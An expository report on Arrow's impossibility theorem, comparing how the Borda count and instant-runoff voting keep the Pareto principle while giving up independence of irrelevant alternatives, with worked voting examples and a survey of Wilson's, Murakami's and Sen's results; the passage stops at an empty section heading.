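# Choosing between the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives: the Borda count and instant-runoff voting

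## What do the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives require, and why do they conflict?

The best-known result in voting theory is Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions that each seem mild. The two main conditions in modern statements of the theorem are the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The Pareto principle requires the group to rank one option above another if everybody prefers it. IIA requires the group's order of any two options to depend only on how each person orders those two, and not on where anyone places a third.

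Any rule that has both properties and works whatever the voters think is a dictatorship. An election designer therefore has to weaken at least one of these conditions, and most theorists keep the Pareto principle and give up part of IIA. Two well-known rules that do this are the Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot, and instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round until one remains.

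### Profiles and rules

Suppose that every voter submits a ranking of all the candidates, from best to worst, without ties. The complete list of rankings in one election is a *profile*. Here is one with twelve voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

Arrow studied rules that take any profile and return a single ranking of all the candidates, with ties allowed. He called such a rule a "social welfare function"; this report uses the plainer term *social ranking rule*. Most elections need only a *voting rule*, which names a winner. Under plurality rule, the predominant voting rule in the United States and the United Kingdom, the candidate with the most first places wins. Here that is A, with five. Plurality rule becomes a social ranking rule if we order the candidates by first places, which gives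 A, B, C. According to the economist Eric Maskin in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), Arrow wanted the full ranking so that a society could move to its second choice if its first proved unavailable.

Rankings don't show how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. A voter who adores A and can barely stand B submits the same ballot as one who slightly prefers A. Arrow left this information out on purpose. He saw no use for it because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. Without that information, the only remaining hint of how strongly a voter prefers A to B is where that voter ranks the other candidates, and IIA forbids a voting rule from using those positions to rank A against B.

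### Arrow's conditions

Textbooks now usually state four conditions on a social ranking rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking for every possible profile. Three voters who rank three candidates without ties can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and the rule has to cope with all of them.
- The Pareto principle: if every voter ranks x above y, the social ranking puts x above y. If all twelve voters above had preferred C to A, A could not finish ahead of C or level with C. (For a voting rule, the principle means that y does not win.)
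- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the other ballots contain. A rule that simply copied the first voter's ballot would satisfy the other three conditions.
- IIA: if every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the social order of x and y is the same in both.

Plurality rule violates the last of these. In the table, it ranks A above B by five first places to four. If the three voters at the bottom switch from C, B, A to B, C, A, then B overtakes A with seven first places. Yet those three voters preferred B to A before and still do, and nobody else has changed their ranking. Maskin thinks preventing this kind of vote splitting is the compelling reason to want IIA, though he thinks the full condition is stronger than necessary for that purpose.

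The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relays Gerry Mackie's 2003 objection to the word "irrelevant", which uses the American presidential election of 2000. IIA excludes what voters thought of Ralph Nader from the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush, just as it excludes what they thought of Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was not running, but Nader was on the ballot, and many people would call him highly relevant. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, proposed "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name. The name is clumsy but right, because the condition concerns what voters think of third candidates and not, on its face, whether those candidates exist.

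Arrow originally derived the Pareto principle from IIA and two other conditions, rather than assuming it. The first condition is that if some voters raise an option on their ballots and nothing else changes, that option stays above every option it already ranked above in the social ranking. The second is that the voting rule does not fix the order of any pair in advance. Given the second condition, some profile puts x above y in the social ranking. If every voter then moves x to the top of their ballot, x must stay above y by the first condition. Everybody now prefers x to y, so by IIA the social ranking must put x above y in every other profile where everybody has that preference. A theorist who abandons Pareto but keeps IIA therefore has to give up at least one of the other two conditions.

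### Why the conditions clash

Under the modern form of Arrow's theorem, no social ranking rule satisfies all four conditions when there are at least two voters and at least three candidates.

The conflict is easiest to see under stronger conditions than Arrow's. Nearly every rule in use treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. It treats candidates alike, so two candidates who swap names on every ballot also swap places in the result. It also responds positively to support. If x overtakes y on someone's ballot, x does not fall against y in the result, and if the two were tied, x now leads. Maskin takes these properties from Kenneth May, who showed in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule with all three when there are just two candidates. IIA extends May's result to larger elections because it requires a rule to handle each pair of candidates as if nobody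 else were standing.

Suppose there are three voters. By IIA, the social order of x and y depends only on which voters prefer x to y, and since the rule treats voters alike, it depends only on how many do. Now suppose a candidate with one supporter could tie or beat a rival with two. Since the rule treats candidates alike, x with one supporter would then tie or beat y with two. If one of y's supporters switches to x, x must be strictly ahead, because support counts positively. But y now has one supporter against x's two, so by the supposition y must tie or beat x. This is a contradiction, so the candidate whom the majority prefers must rank strictly higher in every pair. The same reasoning works for any number of voters.

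Majority rule on every pair then runs into a profile of the kind that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The social ranking would have to place A above B, B above C and C above A, a Condorcet cycle that no ranking can satisfy. A three-way tie would also fail, because each majority requires a strict order.

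Livson and Prokopenko (2025) point out in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that pairwise majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that the outcome be a ranking. They also prove that any method meeting the other conditions produces, for some profile, a cycle through all the candidates, so that it cannot even identify a candidate for first place.

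The symmetric argument makes little visible use of Pareto, because a rule that follows every majority also follows every unanimous electorate. Pareto's role is clearer when we replace equal treatment with the weaker requirement that there be no dictator, as in Arrow's proof for two voters and three options. Suppose that voter 1 prefers x to y, voter 2 prefers y to x, and the social ranking puts x above y. By IIA, it must do so whenever the two voters disagree in this way, wherever they rank z. Now let voter 1 rank the options x, y, z and voter 2 rank them y, z, x. The social ranking still puts x above y, and by Pareto it puts y above z, because both voters do. It therefore puts x above z, although only voter 1 prefers x to z. By IIA, it must then put x above z whenever voter 1 prefers x to z and voter 2 prefers z to x. Similar profiles extend voter 1's power to all the remaining pairs, which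 makes voter 1 a dictator.

The rule could avoid this only by declaring a tie whenever the two voters disagree. Suppose voter 1 ranks x, y, z and voter 2 ranks z, x, y. They disagree about x and z and about y and z, so z ties with both x and y, which means x and y must tie with each other. But both voters prefer x to y, so the Pareto principle requires x to rank strictly above y. Arrow limited the proof to two voters for simplicity, but the result holds for any larger number.

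The two conditions conflict only when combined. Under IIA, if a voting rule ranks x above y in one profile, it must do the same in every profile where each voter ranks x and y the same way. Pareto lets us get from one pair to another. If the rule ranks x above y and every voter prefers y to z, the rule must rank y above z, and therefore x above z.

This conflict depends on unrestricted domain. Sometimes the candidates stand along a line, say from left to right, and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majority voting then always yields a ranking if the number of voters is odd. The twelve-voter profile fits such a line, with C between A and B. It has an even number of voters but still no cycle, since C beats B by 8 to 4 and both beat A by 7 to 5. A candidate who beats every other candidate head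 to head, as C does here, is a *Condorcet winner*.

### The Borda count and instant-runoff voting

The Borda count ranks candidates by their total points. With m candidates, each ballot gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last, so with three candidates the points are 2, 1 and 0. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, proposed the method in the eighteenth century. In the twelve-voter example, A gets 10 points, all from its five first places. B gets 8 from first places and 3 from second places, for a total of 11. C gets 6 from first places and 9 from second places, for a total of 15.

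Instant-runoff voting counts only first places in each round. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to its next remaining choice, and repeats. The social ranking is the reverse of the order of elimination. In the example, C has only three first places and is eliminated first. All three ballots pass to B, who defeats A by 7 to 5.

| Rule | Count | Social ranking |
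|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 5, B 4, C 3 | A, B, C |
| Instant-runoff voting | C out first, then B 7, A 5 | B, A, C |
| Borda count | C 15, B 11, A 10 | C, B, A |
| Majority rule on each pair | C beats both rivals, B beats A | C, B, A |

Three commonly discussed rules elect three different people from identical ballots, even though this profile contains no cyclic preferences, because they use different parts of the ballot. Few voters rank C first, but none rank C last. A rule that gives credit for second places therefore favours C, while a rule that counts first places eliminates C before those second places can count.

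Both the Borda count and instant-runoff voting produce a ranking from every profile, respect unanimity and have no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, both must therefore violate IIA, as small changes to the example show. The Borda count ranks B above A by a single point. If two of the four voters who rank B, C, A switch to C, B, A, they still prefer B to A, but B falls to 9 points while A stays at 10, so A now ranks above B. Under instant-runoff voting, B wins the original example. If two of the five voters who rank A, C, B switch to C, A, B, they still prefer C to B, but the first-place votes become C 5, B 4 and A 3. A is eliminated, its three ballots pass to C, and C defeats B by 8 to 4.

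Instant-runoff voting is used much more widely in public elections than the Borda count. Australia uses it to elect its House of Representatives and calls it preferential voting. Americans call it ranked-choice voting, and Alaska uses it in general elections for Congress and state offices, after a primary that advances four candidates. Alaskans adopted the system in 2020 and narrowly kept it in 2024 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). In November 2026 they rejected repeal again, by 53.52 to 46.48 percent in the unofficial count (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). A few places use the Borda count. Slovenia fills two ethnic-minority seats in its National Assembly with it, and Nauru elects its parliament with a variant that assigns different points.

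### Two ideas with one name

Independence in elections can mean either of two conditions. Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same candidates. If voters change only where they rank z, the collective order of x and y must stay the same. The other condition compares two elections with the same voters and the same preferences. If a candidate withdraws, the remaining candidates must stay in the same collective order. *Spoilers*, losing candidates whose presence changes who wins, concern the second condition. In the twelve-voter example, A is a spoiler under instant-runoff voting because B wins when all three stand, but C beats B by 8 to 4 if A withdraws.

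Arrow seems to have conflated the two. To motivate IIA, he imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He argued that the officials should delete the dead candidate's name from every ranking and apply the rule to the remaining names. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He then tried the Borda count on three voters and four candidates. Two voters rank x, y, z, w and the third ranks z, w, x, y. In Borda points, x has 7, z has 5, y has 4 and w has 2, so x wins. If y is deleted, x and z tie with 4 points each, even though every voter had placed y below x.

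The arithmetic is right, but the example does not violate Arrow's condition. The condition assumes a fixed set of alternatives, as Arrow notes later in the same paper, and violating it takes two profiles. The example has only one, because the list of candidates changes but no voter's preferences do. A small change provides the second profile. If y remains a candidate and the first two voters move y down one place, they rank x, z, y, w. No voter has changed the order of x and z, yet x and z now have 7 points each.

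Under the Borda count, the effect of y's death depends on what the officials do next. If they keep the original count and cross y off the finished ranking, x still wins, so the result is independent of the death. But x's lead over z depends on where the voters had placed y, which Arrow's condition forbids. If they instead recount with only the surviving candidates, as Arrow recommended, the result depends only on how the voters order the survivors, but the death turns x's victory into a tie.

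Theorists have argued over the passage for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example apparently fails to illustrate Arrow's condition. It cites Hansson, who argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, and Ray, who in the same year distinguished several conditions that readers had been mixing up. It also cites Bordes and Tideman, who took the opposite view in 1991. In Arrow's favor, he does ask that the choice among the survivors not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. This compares profiles, because it requires two electorates that agree about the survivors to make the same choice among them. But the story gives no reason why the choices from different sets of survivors should all come from one fixed ranking. The theorem needs that as well, and a Borda recount does not provide it.

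Blin agreed with the critics that the example, taken at face value, has nothing to do with the condition. But he suggested that the rankings people submit may depend on who is running, in which case removing a candidate also changes the profile. In a case he adapted from Luce and Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses steak over spaghetti, then learns that lobster is on the menu, takes this as a sign of a good kitchen, and switches to spaghetti. Tactical voters also have reasons to change their rankings when the set of candidates changes. This argument makes the example relevant to the condition only by adding an assumption about behaviour that Arrow had set aside.

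Maskin connects the two ideas without any such assumption. He represents a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last, and under both rules here the two cases are equivalent. Under the Borda count, a candidate ranked last on every ballot adds one point per ballot to each rival, which does not change the rivals' order. Under instant-runoff voting, that candidate is eliminated with no ballots to transfer. Removing a candidate therefore has the same effect as changing the profile, so every spoiler under either rule is also a violation of Arrow's condition. Some violations involve no spoiler, however. When the two voters moved y from second place to third, the order of x and z changed although nobody had left the race.

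A rule can therefore satisfy part of one idea while violating much of the other. The Borda count satisfies Maskin's *modified IIA*, a weakened form of Arrow's comparison between profiles that lets the social order of x and y also depend on how many candidates each voter ranks between them. Instant-runoff voting satisfies limited guarantees of the second kind, which cover deleting the candidate who finishes last and adding candidates whom every voter ranks side by side.

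## Why not give up the Pareto principle instead?

Both the Borda count and instant-runoff voting satisfy the Pareto principle and violate IIA. A designer could instead choose a rule that fully satisfies IIA but sometimes ranks y above x even though every voter prefers x. Few theorists recommend this, because a result that contradicts every ballot is hard to defend, and the rules that become available without the Pareto principle are nearly as bad as dictatorship.

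Arrow described his conditions as value judgments, so in principle anyone may reject any of them. But he called the Pareto principle, that a community should prefer one state of society to another whenever every member does, "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000), economists normally assume that any reasonable notion of social welfare will respect the principle. The case for it is even clearer in an election. If all twelve voters in the running example preferred C to A and the rule put A ahead, every voter would prefer to see the two swapped, and the officials could not defend the result by citing any voter's preference.

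### What Murakami and Wilson proved

Anyone who keeps IIA and gives up Pareto also has to give up one of two conditions Arrow originally used: that raising an option on the ballots never hurts it, or that the rule doesn't fix the ranking of any pair in advance. In a 1968 book on logic and social choice, Yasusuke Murakami worked out what happens if we drop only the first of these. The economist Robert Wilson published a closely related and better-known theorem in 1972.

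Wilson's theorem uses a condition called *non-imposition*. For any two candidates x and y, there must be at least one profile for which the rule places x level with y or higher, so that no candidate is bound to finish below another whatever the voters think. With three or more candidates, a social ranking rule that has unrestricted domain and satisfies IIA and non-imposition must take one of three forms:

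- A dictatorship. One voter's preferences always become the group's. If the dictator is one of the five voters who rank A, C, B, the social ranking is A, C, B whatever the other eleven do.
- An inverse dictatorship. The social ranking is always one voter's ballot read from bottom to top. The same voter would now produce B, C, A. If all twelve voters came to prefer C to B, this voter included, B would still finish above C.
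- Universal indifference. All the candidates tie, for every profile.

Giving up Pareto therefore makes only two more rules available, inverse dictatorship and universal indifference. An inverse dictatorship gives one voter as much power as an ordinary dictatorship does, since that voter can get any ranking by submitting its reverse if they understand the rule. Under universal indifference, the tie-break decides the whole election.

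Murakami assumed slightly more than Wilson, that for any x and y some profile puts x strictly above y. This excludes universal indifference, so only the two kinds of dictatorship remain. *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice* (Holliday and Kelley, 2020) showed that several later writers were wrong to call Wilson's theorem stronger because its assumption looks weaker. Given IIA and unrestricted domain, a rule meets Murakami's assumption exactly when it meets Wilson's and is not universal indifference, so Murakami had essentially proved Wilson's result four years earlier.

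His proof starts with a case in which every voter prefers x to y and the social ranking places x level with y or higher. By assumption, for any third candidate z, some profile puts y strictly above z in the social ranking. If every voter keeps their order of y and z from that profile but ranks x first, then by IIA the social ranking still has x no lower than y, and y above z, so x is above z. Since every voter prefers x to z here, IIA implies that x is ranked above z in every profile where they all do. Repeating the step gives the same result for every other pair, so the rule satisfies the Pareto principle.

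If the social ranking instead places y level with or above x, although everyone prefers x to y, the same construction, using a profile that puts z above y, shows that the rule reverses every unanimous preference. A tie between x and y would allow both arguments, which contradict each other. So the rule either respects every unanimous preference or reverses every one. In the first case, Arrow's theorem implies that the rule has a dictator. In the second, inverting all its social rankings gives a rule that respects unanimity and still satisfies IIA. This new rule therefore has a dictator, who is the inverse dictator of the original rule.

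In *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle*, Malawski and Zhou (1994) proved a version of the same dichotomy from Wilson's weaker assumption and concluded that the Pareto principle is "virtually redundant" in Arrow's theorem. That description is fair because, if no pair of alternatives has a predetermined order, the principle excludes only inverse dictators and permanent ties.

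Elchanan Mossel's proof in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (2018) shows why unanimity matters so little. It assumes that ballots and results contain no ties, and calls a voter pivotal for a pair if, for some choice of everyone else's votes, that voter's order of the pair decides the social order. Every pair whose order the rule has not fixed has a pivotal voter. Suppose voter 1 is pivotal for a and b, and voter 2 for b and c. Voter 1 can place c above or below both a and b without settling how they order a and b. Voter 2 can likewise place a above or below both b and c without settling how they order b and c. If the other ballots are chosen to make both voters pivotal, the social order of a and c stays the same however the two voters order their own pairs, so they can order those pairs to complete a cycle. Since a ranking cannot contain a cycle, the same voter must be pivotal for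 every pair. With n voters, only 2n rules survive, one dictatorship and one inverse dictatorship for each voter, which makes 24 rules in the twelve-voter example.

### Rules that settle some pairs in advance

The only remaining option is to drop non-imposition too and let the rule itself decide some comparisons. Wilson covered this case in a second theorem. We say that x can match y if the rule ranks x level with or above y for at least one profile. Under IIA, if x can match y and y can match z, then x can match z, because we can build a profile in which voters order x and y as in the first case and y and z as in the second. The relation "can match" is therefore a ranking of the candidates, fixed by the rule before anyone votes. Candidates who can match each other form a cell, and everyone in a higher cell beats everyone in a lower cell in every election.

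Wilson's first theorem applies again within any cell of three or more alternatives, so the cell has a dictator, an inverse dictator or a permanent tie. The rule can use a method most people would call democratic, such as a majority vote, only in a cell of exactly two alternatives.

In the twelve-voter example, suppose the rule places A and B in the upper cell and C alone in the lower one, and a majority decides between A and B. The social ranking is then B, A, C. This rule satisfies IIA, has no dictator and returns a ranking for every profile. But it puts C, the Condorcet winner, last, and would do so even if all twelve voters ranked C first.

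Mossel proved that, when neither ballots nor results may contain ties, a rule satisfies IIA if and only if it has a fixed order of cells, with a dictator or inverse dictator over each cell of three or more options and any method that responds to the votes in each cell of two. If ties are allowed, a dictator may be indifferent between two options and leave the choice to others. Mossel and Tamuz (2018) worked out every way of doing this in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*. In their example, a company ranks four options and the chief executive's preferences come first. If the chief executive is indifferent between x and y, a subordinate decides, and if the subordinate is indifferent too, x ranks above y. If the chief executive is indifferent between z and w, the other employees vote. This arrangement satisfies IIA and the Pareto principle,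 but the staff influence the ranking only where the chief executive is indifferent.

Without dictators, the voters' share of the decisions shrinks as the number of candidates grows. Only a cell of two candidates leaves a pair for the voters to decide, so with ten candidates, who form 45 pairs, the voters decide at most five. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly established a more general trade-off in 1993. Under IIA, the rule fixes at least half of all pairs in advance unless some individual can decide at least half of them. *A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem* (Cato and Sekiguchi, 2010) restates and extends this result. The rule fixes more pairs when power is spread more evenly. Suppose three people each control one cell of a set of six candidates. The rule fixes 11 of the 15 pairs if the cells contain three, two and one candidates, and 12 if each contains two.

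Voters have little say in an election whose rules fix most of the head-to-head results in advance. Holliday and Kelley (2022) survey these results in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* and conclude that weakening Pareto "does not significantly improve the situation".

### Sen's case against Pareto

Dropping the Pareto principle does little to help us keep IIA, but the principle could still be wrong, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) begins with the familiar complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours prefer white. Sen turned this into a very weak condition. For each person, society must rank at least one pair of options, differing only in some private matter, the way that person does.

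The best-known example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude wants nobody to read it but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it but would enjoy corrupting Prude with it even more.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

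Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's affair, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's affair, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". As Econlib's account of the example explains, these three rankings form a cycle, so whichever option society chooses, it has ranked another one higher.

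The Pareto principle excludes only the outcome in which Lewd reads the book, since both he and Prude would prefer that Prude read it. A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) overstates what the principle demands. It calls Prude's reading the book the pair's "joint first preference" and says that the principle requires it, but Prude's first preference is that nobody reads it. The conflict with liberty is still real, because Lewd would read the book if each of them decided for himself.

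Sen's argument does not use IIA, so giving up IIA does not protect against it. The Borda count satisfies Pareto, but it gives 3 points to Prude reading the book, 2 to nobody reading it and 1 to Lewd reading it, so Prude has to read a book he would rather not read.

Giving up Pareto also doesn't make room for both liberty and IIA in this example. Suppose Prude would rather read the book than have nobody read it, while Lewd would rather nobody read it than read it himself. Their two rights put "Prude" above "nobody" and "nobody" above "Lewd", and hence "Prude" above "Lewd". If both change their minds, the same rights put "Lewd" above "Prude". In both cases, the result holds however the two men compare "Prude" with "Lewd". IIA makes the social order of those two outcomes depend only on that comparison, so it cannot allow both results. As Cato and Sekiguchi note, David Kelsey proved in 1985 that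 a form of Sen's conflict survives when non-imposition replaces Pareto. They add that a rule can satisfy IIA and grant everyone a private pair if it gives up non-imposition as well. Each private pair is then a cell, and the rule fixes the order of every other pair, which is four of the six pairs when there are two people and four options.

Sen also objected more generally to the Pareto principle as a limited form of *welfarism*, his name for the doctrine that judgments about which state of society is better should rest on individual welfare alone. In Arrow's framework, preferences are the only measure of welfare, so under welfarism rights, equality and people's motives count only so far as they are reflected in people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show how unattractive the full doctrine can be. Peter is very rich, Paul is destitute, and we can transfer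 a little from Peter to Paul. Paul is for the transfer and Peter is against it. If Paul were the rich one and Peter the poor one, Paul would still be for a transfer from Peter to him, and Peter would still be against it. The preferences are the same in both cases, so a welfarist has to judge the two transfers alike.

The Pareto principle applies only when everyone wants the same thing, so it has no bearing on Peter and Paul, who disagree. This restriction makes it much milder than the doctrine behind it, but Sen thought it could still be too strong. In the book example, Prude and Lewd agree that Prude, not Lewd, should read the book only because each cares about what the other reads, and one may reasonably doubt whether such preferences deserve any weight.

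### How far the objection reaches elections

Social choice theory covers much more than voting. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) presents the field's central question as how to reach judgments about a whole society, such as judgments of social welfare, the public interest or aggregate poverty, when its members have different preferences and circumstances. Someone making such a judgment may well want to know why people prefer what they do, but an election officer should not.

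Sen's conflict does not arise here, because who represents a district is not any one voter's private affair, so no voter has a claim to settle the order of A and B alone. The complaint about welfarism also loses most of its force, because a voting rule is supposed to ignore everything except the ballots. An official who moved a candidate up because the candidate was kinder to the poor would be committing fraud.

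Referendums are a harder case, because a ballot question can concern how people live. But the Pareto principle is unlikely to oppress anyone there, because it applies only if every voter agrees, including the people whose private lives are at stake. Someone who fears that a majority will vote on the colour of other people's walls has good reason to keep the question off the ballot, but no reason to want a counting rule that overrides unanimous votes.

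Sen's argument thus gives a serious reason to restrict the Pareto principle in judgments of social welfare, but very little reason to restrict it when choosing among candidates.

### The defence of full independence

If we keep the Pareto principle, IIA has to fail in some cases, and some theorists regard that as a real loss. The most practical reason is that IIA protects against spoilers. It would prevent the vote splitting that puts A ahead of B under plurality rule in the twelve-voter example. Every spoiler under the Borda count or instant-runoff voting is also a violation of IIA, so either rule would have no spoilers if it fully satisfied IIA.

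A second defence concerns strength of preference. Arrow wanted to stop us from inferring that a voter who ranks x, z, y feels more strongly about x and y than one who ranks y, x, z, just because z lies between them in the first ranking. In a passage quoted in Mackie's (2003) chapter *Is democracy meaningless?*, he explained that his conditions together exclude comparing people's utilities, whether by direct measurement or "by comparison with other alternative social states". In the 1963 edition of his book he added that social judgments should rest on observable behaviour, and that nobody can observe preferences among unavailable options. The argument also has a democratic version. Thomas Schwartz, cited by Holliday and Kelley, questioned in 1986 whether intensity should play a role in voting even if we could measure and compare it.

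The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence (I) on the grounds that it limits tactical voting. If moving a third candidate can change the order of x and y, voters have a reason to misreport where they rank that candidate. McLean wrote in 2003, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to the same entry, this concern played no part in Arrow's own presentation.

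John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn, also political scientists, defend the condition by restating it for one voter at a time. If a voter swaps two neighbouring candidates on a ballot, only the social comparison between those two may change. This is equivalent to IIA, because any change of ballots that preserves every voter's order of x and y can be broken down into a series of such swaps of other pairs. The condition sounds more reasonable this way than in Arrow's wording, because it would be odd for the social ranking of v and w to change when one person changes their mind about x and y.

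In 1982 William Riker drew the most far-reaching conclusion, which is that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Those who follow his argument accept that a method for finding the will of the people ought to meet Arrow's conditions, and they draw the same conclusion because no acceptable method meets them.

### The replies

Gerry Mackie, whose book is largely an answer to Riker, argues that IIA is too strong to support Riker's conclusion. Mackie observes that slightly weaker versions of the condition admit the Borda count and the Young–Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences. If so, Riker's conclusion depends on the exact strength of one technical assumption. Mackie also cites Brian Barry and Russell Hardin, who wrote in 1982 that part of the condition's power comes from how hard it is to see what it means or why it matters, and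 that readers of Arrow's proof tend to take it for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly finds it surprising how little anyone has said in the condition's favour over the decades.

At best, Arrow's argument from observability justifies excluding only preferences about options that nobody can choose. In Mackie's example of the 2000 election, voters' opinions of Nader were as observable as their opinions of Bush and Gore.

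Donald Saari, a mathematician who favours the Borda count, objects that IIA discards the information that voters have coherent rankings. The three voters in Condorcet's cycle each have a coherent ranking, and by two to one they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Three confused voters would produce the same tallies if two of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third had all of those preferences reversed. A rule that treats voters alike and examines each pair in isolation must give both groups the same result, although a cycle accurately describes only the second group's preferences.

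Holliday and Kelley make a related point with two profiles of three voters. In the first, the first and third voters rank a, b, c and the second ranks b, a, c. In the second, the voters form a Condorcet cycle, with rankings a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b. Ranking a above b seems reasonable in the first profile. In the second, the candidates are in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats voters and candidates alike cannot rank any of them above another without creating a cycle. Yet IIA requires the same verdict on a and b in both profiles, because each voter has the same preference between them in both. Holliday and Kelley accept that only the votes on a and b should measure a's advantage over b. But they think it is wrong to require that an advantage of a given size always be enough to rank a above b, whatever the rest of the profile looks like. This seems to me the most persuasive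 of the replies, because it keeps the plausible part of IIA and identifies the assumption that fails.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects to IIA on grounds of fairness, using an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Ann favors moving one apple and one orange from Bob to her, and Bob opposes it. To choose between the two divisions, it would help to know whether the present one is free of envy, meaning that neither person would rather have the other's basket. But that depends on what they think of a third option, in which they exchange baskets, and IIA does not allow the social ranking of the first two options to depend on preferences about a third. Like Sen's objection to Pareto, this one matters more for judgments of social welfare than for elections.

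Ian Little went further in 1952 and questioned any condition that relates the results for different profiles. He argued that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new social order and need not require it to correspond to the old one in any particular way. This objection is less convincing for voting rules, because a country adopts its rule before anyone has voted, and voters can fairly ask that similar ballots not produce wildly different results. But that is a much weaker requirement than that the results match pair by pair.

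The arguments about spoilers and tactical voting hold up better against these replies than the others do, but Arrow's theorem still makes it impossible to insist on the whole condition. These arguments do support keeping as much independence as possible. Maskin takes this position, and he wants a condition strong enough to prevent vote splitting but weak enough to let a rule use evidence of how strongly voters feel.

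It is harder to say exactly how many theorists prefer Pareto to IIA. Holliday and Kelley distinguish two broad responses to Arrow's theorem. Many who work on social welfare assume that we can compare one person's utility with another's, which lets them satisfy both the Pareto principle and a version of IIA. Many who work on voting keep ranked ballots and advocate rules that violate IIA drastically, such as the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and Copeland's method, which scores candidates by their head-to-head victories. So many theorists give up IIA, though perhaps not most. More support the Pareto principle, since neither response abandons it.

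## How much of independence has to be given up?

If we keep the Pareto principle, the mildest ways of weakening IIA do not give us a usable rule. Some are equivalent to full IIA, and others replace Arrow's dictator with a voter whose preferences the social ranking can never reverse. To get a usable rule, we have to either let the order of two candidates flip even when no voter has reordered them, or accept less than a full ranking.

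### Larger sets of candidates

IIA applies to candidates two at a time. We could instead apply it three at a time and require only that the social order of any three candidates x, y and z depend on nothing but how voters rank those three. In 1971 Julian Blau proved that, with more than three candidates, this requirement implies full IIA, so voters' opinions of z still cannot affect the order of x and y. The same holds for sets of any fixed size k, provided k is at least two and smaller than the number of candidates.

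Suppose that k is 3 and the candidates are w, x, y and z. Take any two profiles in which every voter orders x and y the same way, however much the profiles differ otherwise. We can connect them through an intermediate profile. On each ballot, write x and y in that voter's order, insert z where it stood relative to them in the first profile, and insert w where it stood relative to them in the second. If z and w belong in the same gap, either order will do. One voter's ballots might look like this:

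| Profile | Ballot |
|---|---|
| First | z, x, w, y |
| Intermediate | z, x, y, w |
| Second | x, z, y, w |

The first and intermediate profiles agree on x, y and z, so the rule orders x and y the same way in both. The intermediate and second profiles agree on x, y and w, so the rule again orders x and y the same way in both. The rule therefore orders x and y the same way in the first and second profiles, even though the voters may have moved both z and w.

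In *Restricting the domain allows for weaker independence*, Kruger and Sanver use the same device to go from sets of any size k to sets of size k − 1, and so on down to pairs. Each step needs two candidates outside the smaller set, so k must be less than the total number of candidates. When k equals the total, the condition requires only that identical ballots give identical results, which every rule satisfies.

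The proof also needs unrestricted domain, since a voter must be free to submit the intermediate ballot. Kruger and Sanver describe six rankings of four candidates for which the proof fails, because the order of any three candidates determines the position of the fourth. If voters could submit only those six rankings, every rule, including the Borda count, would satisfy the condition for sets of three, while Arrow's theorem would still rule out pairwise IIA. But a public election could not refuse the other 18 of the 24 possible rankings.

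Relaxing IIA only where voters are indifferent between candidates still leaves a dictator or an inverse dictator, as Tanaka (2003) showed in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*. The only added freedom is that a rule like the Borda count can decide between two candidates when the dictator is indifferent.

### Ignoring only some candidates

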